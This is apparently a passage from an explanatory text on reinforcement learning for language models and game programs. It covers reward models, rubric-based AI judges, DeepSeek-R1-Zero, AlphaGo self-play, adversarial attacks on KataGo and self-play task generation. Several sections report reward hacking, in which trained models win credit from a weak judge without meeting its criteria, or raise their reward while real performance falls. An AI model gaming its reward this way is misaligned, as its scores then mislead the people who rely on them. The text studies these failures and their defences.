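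The reward model uses a softmax to turn the scores of two responses into the probability that a person prefers each one. If the scores are 2 and 1, the first response has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training lowers the negative log of the probability the model gives to each recorded choice. If the person chose the second response, which the model gave a probability of only 27%, the update raises the second score and lowers the first, each by 0.73 times the step size. The reward model therefore learns from people's recorded choices, as in supervised learning, and then supplies scores for reinforcement learning.

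As with any softmax, only the difference between the scores matters, so a high score means that people would probably prefer the response to another one, which may itself be poor. The score also reflects whatever influenced the recorded choices, including length and tone. The reward model learned from a fixed set of pairs, but the policy keeps changing and may start to write responses unlike any in that set.

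While developing its R1 model, DeepSeek-AI found that the reward kept rising during one training run as performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The reward came from a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, which another DeepSeek model had judged in place of people. The company had already tried to remove two known biases by asking for four judgments of each pair with the order of the responses randomised, and by keeping the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the data set. In the last stage of R1's training, it used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

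*RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training a policy against a learned reward model, past a certain point, lowered its score from a separate "gold" reward model standing in for the true objective. Common defences include averaging several reward models and stopping training early. A KL penalty also helps by keeping the policy's output closer to the kind of text the reward model was trained to compare.

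### AI judges with a rubric

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, such as "names the correct drug" or "warns about the main side effect". An AI judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and third, it earns 0.7. The reward can be wrong if the judge misreads the response or if the rubric leaves out something important.

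In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak model, as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and used three much stronger models to check whether the response met them. The share of new credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

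The model had learned to get credit from the judge without meeting the criteria. In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In others, the judge credited a claim that the response never stated, or accepted a response that was only on the right topic. The training reward did not reveal the problem, since it was still at or near its highest value at the end of every run. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the medical model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

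A stronger judge greatly reduced these errors. The share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. But even with the stronger judge, strong models using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while those judging without it preferred the original model's. Training had improved completeness, which the rubrics rewarded, but factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined, because a more accurate judge cannot correct for qualities that the rubric leaves out.

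*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. Noise averages out over many attempts, but a bias consistently favours the same kind of response, so training can increase it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, which makes any single flaw less reliable as a source of reward. The judge still scores all the responses in a group on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

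### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of training a language model on rewards alone is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-AI skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it expected human examples to restrict the kinds of reasoning the model would try. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers, but gave no instructions on how to reason.

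DeepSeek-AI's reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The first was for accuracy. A rule compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference, and a compiler and test cases checked programs. The second was for placing the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek-AI did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because it had seen such models exploited during large-scale training.

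Each update used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions, and GRPO computed the advantages within each group of 16. The system generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the data were slightly off-policy. Training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million responses, and took roughly 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. The estimated rental cost was $202,000, not including training the base model.

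The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest of five levels in MATH, another set of competition problems.

The responses also grew much longer, although the reward was not based on length. The model checked its work, revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after about 8,000 updates. At update 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the late improvement therefore came from allowing longer responses.

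Two features of the base model affect how to interpret these results. It had probably seen many worked solutions, because its training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It also scored 15.6% on the AIME before training on rewards, so many groups of 16 would have contained at least one success. Training could therefore make successes more common from the first update, which would have been impossible if the model had always failed.

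The base model may also have seen some test questions. DeepSeek-AI removed text that shared long word sequences with them, but acknowledges that this would not catch paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on China's 2024 national high-school mathematics olympiad is better evidence, because the contest took place after the cutoff for the base model's training data.

### After R1-Zero

R1-Zero was hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response, and it followed only 46.6% of prompts correctly on a test of detailed instructions. To make a more useful model, DeepSeek-AI returned to the base model and alternated between examples and rewards:

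1. SFT on thousands of readable, conversational solutions.
2. RL with rule-based rewards, including one for keeping to a single language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning responses that had passed a check.
4. RL with both rule-based and preference rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, suggests that preference rewards were practical in the last stage of R1's training only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning more robust.

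After the first stage, the new model followed 71.7% of the detailed instructions but scored only 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI blames the low AIME score on the small number of examples. After the fourth stage, the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on the AIME and followed 83.3% of the detailed instructions. It was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but its mathematics results were mixed. It scored 78.8% on the Chinese olympiad, down from R1-Zero's 88.1%.

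An AI researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that R1 had been "quite influential". Many later systems kept its basic method of sampling groups of answers and checking them automatically, but changed the details. Lambert reports that many developers now leave out the KL penalty when they train on verifiable tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments are part of a wider effort to extend the method to medicine, science and other areas where no simple rule can check an answer.

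Jiang and colleagues describe several methods that address groups with no successes by bringing examples back into RL. One switches to SFT on the hardest questions. Another gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest, so that some attempts succeed and the group produces an update.

Tajwar and colleagues instead changed how much each success counts. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their method matched or beat GRPO on four tests and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to find a correct answer when a perfect verifier could pick it out. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up the same objective, the logarithm of the success probability, and shows its connection to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Plain RL raises only pass@1, while this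 objective gives some weight to every value of k.

The training before RL also matters. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) show in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* that a policy-gradient update barely changes the probability of a token the model already strongly favours. If all the other tokens together have a probability of ε, the change is roughly proportional to ε². A model that has settled on one way to begin a solution is therefore slow to change, even when solutions that begin that way often fail.

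RRV and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,000 school mathematics questions, using different problem-solving strategies. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions before training it with GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, its pass@64 was 6.55% higher than with GRPO alone.

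## Learning by playing against oneself

The rules of a two-player game determine who won, so they can supply the reward. A program that plays against copies of itself therefore doesn't need examples from people or anyone to score its attempts. Its opponent also stays close to its own strength, so the results of its games remain informative.

### AlphaGo's second stage

AlphaGo's first network learned to predict human moves. For the second stage of training, Silver and colleagues copied that network, including its parameters, and trained the copy on the results of games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and no reward before the end of the game.

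The new update is the supervised one multiplied by the result of the game. For each move the program played, the computer finds the gradient of the move's log-probability, as if a human expert had played it, and multiplies that gradient by +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program plays the first. The update pushes their scores in the direction (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1) if the program wins and (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1) if it loses. Every move in a game gets the same multiplier, so a blunder in a won game becomes more probable. GRPO similarly gives every token in a response the same advantage.

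The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without using any search, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

AlphaGo also used self-play to generate training data for a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. When Silver and colleagues trained this network on complete human games, it memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network could learn to recognise the game instead of judging the position. The team then trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

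Self-play is much older than AlphaGo. Arthur Samuel's checkers program practised against a copy of itself in the 1950s. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing itself and came close to the level of the best human players. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) counts TD-Gammon among the advances that came from experiment and engineering, and notes that many theoretical questions remain open.

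### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it with random parameters and gave it only the rules. Its single network has two outputs. The first, p, assigns a probability to each move. The second, v, predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

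Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before every move, it runs a search that produces a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. It picks its move at random according to π.
3. When the game ends, it stores each position together with π and the result, z. The result is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win, and −1 otherwise.
4. The computer adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
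5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the value to update a running average for every move along the line.

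At each point, the simulation follows the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.7 and nine visits gets a bonus proportional to 0.07, while an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets one proportional to 0.1. If their average values are equal, the search tries the less probable move next. The network's probabilities therefore guide the search without preventing it from finding that another move is better.

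Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the positions that follow C have higher values. The search therefore returns to C more often, and ends with 320 visits to A, 160 to B and 1,120 to C. In the simplest setting, π is each move's share of the visits, here (0.2, 0.1, 0.7).

### The loss, term by term

The network's parameters, θ, change by gradient descent on this loss:

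l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If v is 0.4 and the player wins, the error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. Over many games from similar positions, the average error is lowest when v equals the average result. A v of 0.4 is right for a player who wins 70% of games and loses 30%, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

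The second term is cross-entropy. To calculate πᵀ log p, the computer multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adds up the products. In the example, the term is about 1.84 and would fall to about 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The push on the three scores is π − p, or (−0.5, −0.1, +0.6), as in distillation from a teacher with probabilities π.

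In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of all the squared parameters, and c is a small constant. This term discourages large parameter values, which helps prevent the network from fitting accidental details of its training games.

### From one result to many targets

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves and has one result. AlphaGo's second stage multiplied the update for every move by that result. AlphaGo Zero still uses the result to train v, but its search gives p a separate target for each position, with a probability for every legal move (typically about 250). The target for a move does not depend on who won that game, so a good move can become more probable even when the player later loses.

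The fitting step is therefore supervised learning, with inputs, target answers, a cross-entropy loss and instructive feedback. The targets come from a search rather than a person, and they are useful because the search usually chooses much stronger moves than the network would alone. Once the network has learned to choose similar moves directly, a new search can start from those improved choices and look further. However, the search relies on the network's value estimates, so its targets can be wrong. The results of finished games, which depend only on the rules, correct those estimates over time.

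Producing these targets takes a great deal of computation. The first AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games. Each game had about 150 moves, and each move took 1,600 simulations, for a total of more than a trillion simulations. Training updated the network 700,000 times, each time on 2,048 positions.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's specialised processors while AlphaGo Lee used 48. It also beat a network of the same design that had learned from human games, and it came to play some corner sequences that were new to Go more often than the known ones.

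Better network design accounts for part of the gain. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same self-play games, a newer kind of layer raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one raised it by about another 600.

A second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without search, its network scored only 3,055, so search still added 2,130 points after 3.1 million updates. The full program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic algorithm but also drew on human data. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

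### Going round in circles

AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, but self-play does not guarantee improvement. A program's average result against an exact copy of itself does not measure progress, because in a game that treats both players alike, that average is zero however well the program plays. Developers therefore have to test new versions against other opponents.

A program that trains against itself can beat its previous version in every game without getting better overall. For example, if a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors trains against a copy of itself, it learns to play paper. Training against paper then teaches it scissors, and training against scissors brings it back to rock after three rounds.

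Training against a pool of past opponents slows this cycle. Suppose the pool contains one version that plays rock and one that plays paper. Against a random choice of the two, paper wins half its games and draws the rest, for an average score of +0.5, while scissors averages zero. The next version therefore plays paper again. Scissors becomes the better choice only when paper makes up more than two-thirds of the pool. As the pool grows, each new version changes the proportions less, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one-third each.

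In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The newest version of a self-play program may still play only one move, so the program has to use the average of its past versions to get this protection. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cite proofs that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium.

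In AlphaGo's second training stage, Silver and colleagues similarly chose opponents from a pool of earlier versions of the network to prevent it from overfitting to its current version. But in practice, training only approximates the best reply to a pool, and the pool contains only strategies that training has already produced.

How much cycles matter in Go was an open question. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that real games become more transitive as players improve. In a fully transitive game, if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. If the argument is right, cycles would mainly be a problem for weak players and would matter little for a program as strong as AlphaGo Zero.

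### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

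The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game ends when both players pass, and under KataGo's scoring rules a player gets no points for an area that contains stray enemy stones. The adversary secured a small corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

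Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The second adversary led KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed ring, which KataGo failed to protect from capture. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The original KataGo lost 72% of games even at 10 million simulations per move.

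The adversary beat KataGo, which plays far above human level, but lost to human amateurs, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. KataGo is still strong against ordinary opponents, since almost none of them play like the adversary. But human experts learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it, so the weakness was not limited to one opponent or one network.

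### Later defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's training. From December 2022, its developer started 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might have made large rings hard for KataGo to recognise. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

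| Defence | Against earlier adversaries | Against an adversary trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Usually won more than 95% of games | Lost 42% of games |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary | Lost 78% of games |

The losses in the last column occurred at 65,536 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. Most of the successful attacks used a variant of the ring. The variants looked similar to people, but the defended programs did not reliably apply what they had learned from one to another.

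Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones and then used the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the program that had gone through nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computation used to train that program. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack took comparatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence.

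Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, because the transformer was vulnerable too. A program that plays only opponents with its own strengths and blind spots may rarely explore positions it misjudges. They have not shown this directly, and a much deeper transformer might behave differently. They suggest training with a varied population of strategies, which extends the idea of the opponent pool, or with algorithms designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. In August, KataGo's developers began moving its public training run to transformers to improve strength and efficiency (KataGo, 2026).

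### Language models that set their own tasks

Most uses of a language model have no opponent or winner, so researchers usually divide self-play into two roles. A proposer writes a task, and a solver attempts it several times. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for tasks of suitable difficulty. Both roles usually start from the same model.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, compare the reward formulas of several such systems. Write s for the share of attempts that succeed. In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns 1 − s, or nothing if every attempt fails. In R-Zero, it earns 1 − 2|s − ½|, less a penalty for repeating questions. With eight attempts, the rewards are:

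| Successful attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero's proposer | R-Zero's proposer, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve, while R-Zero gives it to tasks that the solver gets right half the time. Both discourage tasks that the solver always gets right, which would give the solver no update under GRPO. But these rewards are only as reliable as the judge that decides which attempts succeeded.

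### Proofs, programs, games and votes

The strictest feedback comes from a formal proof checker. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses one called Verus. The proposer writes a specification, which states precisely which inputs a program must accept and what it must do with them. The solver writes a Rust program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Verus accepts the program only if the proof covers every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests would cover only a few.

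Verification guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If the specification requires only a sorted list as output, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Verus also rejects some correct programs because it cannot confirm their proofs, so Wilf and colleagues fine-tuned the solver on accepted programs and did not penalise rejected ones. A mistaken rejection then loses a training example but does not make the solver less likely to produce a correct program.

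The training started with a 3-billion-parameter model and 274 existing specifications, and used no human-written solutions. After self-play, the model solved 65.6% of those 274 problems on the first attempt. A model trained the same way but without newly proposed problems solved 34.5%. On two other sets of problems, the self-play model solved 25.3% and 16.2%, while the model trained without new problems solved 11.0% of each.

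Wilf and colleagues then trained on all the solver's programs, whether or not Verus had accepted them. The three scores fell to 31.8%, 11.3% and 7.8%, no better overall than training without any new problems, so the new problems helped only when training was limited to programs Verus had accepted.

The gains also depended on alternating between the roles. Writing 1,000 new problems all at once led to a first-attempt score of 21.0% on the original set, while spreading the same number over five rounds led to 42.3%. The proposer had only loose control over difficulty. The solver passed 55% of its attempts on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

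Mathematical proofs allow the same approach. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the proposer takes a problem that the solver has not yet solved and writes a related but simpler one. The proof checker Lean then judges the solver's attempts at both.

Absolute Zero uses code execution instead. In one of its tasks, the proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output. Running the program gives the right answer, so no one needs to write a proof. Unlike a proof checker, execution only establishes what the program does on that input, but that is all the solver has to predict.

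*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to one difficult programming problem at a time. The proposer writes simpler practice problems, each with a program that solves it, which it runs to get the answers. For a problem about common divisors in a list of numbers, it first asked for the largest number that divides at least K of them. After practicing on these problems, the solver attempts the original one. On difficult problems that the model could sometimes solve, the share of correct solutions rose by 35 percentage points, even with no way to check answers to the original problem. There was no gain when the original model almost never found the answer.

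In SPIRAL, copies of a language model play text versions of simple games, such as noughts and crosses and a small form of poker. The rules determine the winner, as they do in Go, and no proposer has to write tasks. This signal is reliable, but it rewards whatever beats the current opponent, which may or may not include reasoning that is useful elsewhere. Training can also cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

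R-Zero has its solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct, without an outside judge. This works for any question with a short, definite answer, even if no program can check that answer, but not for essays or conversations, where two good responses rarely match.

Yu and colleagues compared Absolute Zero and R-Zero on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.9 to 52.8 with Absolute Zero and to 53.7 with R-Zero. R-Zero scored higher despite its less reliable judge, perhaps because it can practise on a wider range of questions, while Absolute Zero is limited to code. However, the difference is small, and Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took Absolute Zero's scores from another paper.

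In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to extend self-play to open-ended tasks. A proposer writes a question and a hint. The proposer gets a higher reward when the hint makes the solver's original answer less probable, which suggests that the hint contained something the solver had not used. The solver then learns to prefer the answer it gives with the hint. Scores rose by up to 3.74 points on a test of open-ended instructions and 5.21 on a mathematics contest. But a misleading hint can also change the solver's answer, and the method does not check hints directly. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the method, but the guarantee holds only if the answers with hints are better most of the time.

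### Explorer-Zero

Long tasks on a computer or in a simulated world pose two further problems. The proposer may generate an impossible task, and a solver that fails at the last step gets the same zero reward as one that achieved nothing. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by having the proposer carry out its own task first.

The proposer explores the environment, announces a task and then completes it. Along the way it can mark subtasks, such as finding an object before moving it somewhere else. The system saves the environment's state at each marked subtask and at the end. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the description of the task. If its final state matches the proposer's, it earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, it earns the share of subtasks it completed, so finishing one of two subtasks earns 0.5.

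This partial reward lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose four of eight failed attempts complete one of two subtasks and the other four complete none. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.25, so the advantages are +1 for the first four and −1 for the others. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight advantages would be zero.

The proposer receives the highest reward for tasks that the solver completes half the time, and extra rewards for marking subtasks and using different kinds of actions. Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated household (ALFWorld), a simulated science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a set of everyday apps (AppWorld). They used models with 4 billion parameters for the first two and 30 billion for AppWorld. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. Self-Challenging is another self-play method, whose proposer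 does not learn.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| RL on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then RL on human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero came close to the results of training on human-written tasks in AppWorld, whose original tasks and checks took people five months to create. It still relied on environments that people had built. Training with self-play first and human-written tasks afterwards gave the best results, but it also used 200 extra training steps.

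Liu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the solver's most common final state was taken as the answer, the method scored 29.5% in AppWorld. Having the proposer explore and complete the task raised the score to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. Each change affected both the tasks and the rewards, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from better tasks and how much from better feedback. The share of attempts that earned no reward ended at about 22% with subtasks, compared with 39% without them.

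### When the judge is wrong

The three-choice model shows how a majority vote can reinforce a wrong answer. A usually wins the vote, so it receives a reward of 1 and the correct answer, C, receives none. The average update to the three scores is then (+0.21, −0.14, −0.07). One step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 0.70 to about 0.76 and lowers that of C from 0.10 to about 0.08, which makes A even more likely to win the next vote.

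*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Majority voting is therefore least reliable on the questions where the model has the most to learn.

Even so, training on votes often works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that rewards based on the model's own outputs frequently produce most of the improvement that true rewards do. On questions outside the training set that the majority had answered wrongly, training produced a correct majority about three times as often as sampling again would have. The paper concludes that the harm depends less on how many votes are wrong than on whether the errors are consistent across questions. The effects of unrelated errors on the parameters can largely cancel out, while the effects of errors that come from the same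 misconception add up.

Adding a learned verifier can help, but the verifier can fail too. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to check answers. Performance fell when the researchers stopped using the checks to filter the majority's answers, even though the model then had more examples to train on. When they combined majority voting with an existing method for training a model to check its own work, the model learned to reject every solution, and its accuracy declined. Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers helped prevent this.

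*Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the reward from the gate, a filter that decides which proposed tasks enter the training data. The experiments tested seven combinations of proposer reward, solver reward and gate on each of two tasks. One task was predicting the output of Python programs, and the other used a small artificial language with 15 operators to rule out complications specific to Python. Without the gate, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design. Giving the proposer access to the true answers made the collapse faster when the solver's reward still came from its own outputs, so better feedback for one role does not always improve the whole system.

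Self-play can also stall because the tasks become too similar. Yu and colleagues report that Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early and can then get worse. They attribute this to training that reinforces existing errors and a proposer that increasingly writes familiar kinds of questions. To counter this, they showed the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and included such examples in the solver's training. With about 11,600 human examples, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an average of 56.7, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the full set of 232,000.

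## How much each signal tells the learner

Feedback for a language model can range from a probability for every token to a single pass or fail after thousands of tokens. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, for comparing these signals.

### Bits from an answer and bits from a score

One bit is the information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss. More generally, an event with probability p gives −log₂ p bits when it happens, so a one-in-eight event gives 3 bits. This quantity is the cross-entropy loss with a base-2 logarithm instead of the natural one.

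When the three-choice model receives the correct answer, C, to which it had given a probability of 0.1, the answer supplies −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. A pass-or-fail score also supplies 3.32 bits if the attempt passes, but that happens only one time in ten. A failure has a probability of 0.9, so it supplies just 0.15 bits. The average is

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits

This average is the entropy of the score. For any chance of success p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is never more than 1 bit.

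| Chance of success, p | Bits from the correct answer | Average bits from a pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

As p approaches zero, the information in the answer grows without limit, while the information in the score falls to zero. The score provides the most information at p = 0.5 and decreases symmetrically as p moves toward 0 or 1. An untrained language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens starts in the top row. If each tenfold improvement in p takes about the same amount of computation, as the scaling of language models suggests, a model trained only on scores would receive less than half a bit per attempt during four of the five tenfold steps.

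A score cannot hold more information about the task than the right answer does, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out the score of every attempt. The table can seem to favour scores when p is above 0.5 because the entropy also counts the model's own randomness. A model that picks C 90% of the time, for example, sometimes fails only because it happened to pick something else. For a fairer comparison, suppose the model's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the true chances that each answer is correct. Seeing the answer then supplies 1.16 bits on average, and scoring one of the model's own attempts supplies 0.81.

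The peak at 0.5 helps explain why self-play works well. If draws are impossible, a game against an equal opponent supplies a full bit. A game against an opponent the program beats 80% of the time supplies 0.72 bits on average, and at 99% the average falls to 0.08. AlphaGo Zero also had much more to learn from than the result of each game, because its search produced a target for every move.

### Long attempts

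The gap widens when each attempt is long. Toby Ord estimates its size in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, so a pass-or-fail score supplied less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Text prediction can supply up to about 16 bits per token at the start of training, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. An agent that writes a million tokens before it passes or fails receives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

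Ord checks the 3-bit figure against the size of GPT-4, assuming it has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, the model has room for 3 bits per token. But a parameter's usable capacity may be much smaller than its storage size. Earlier experiments found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 room for only 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times the per-token limit for a 10,000-token attempt with a single score.

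As Ord notes, these figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and training may fall well short of them. Ord argues that RL succeeds despite its low ceiling because scarce information limits the breadth of learning more than the depth. A model could then become very strong at the tasks it practises while improving less on everything else.

### A test with small adapters

If rewards supply so little information, a model should need few trainable parameters to store it. John Schulman tested this prediction in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter.

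Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, large tables of numbers that each layer uses to transform its input. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

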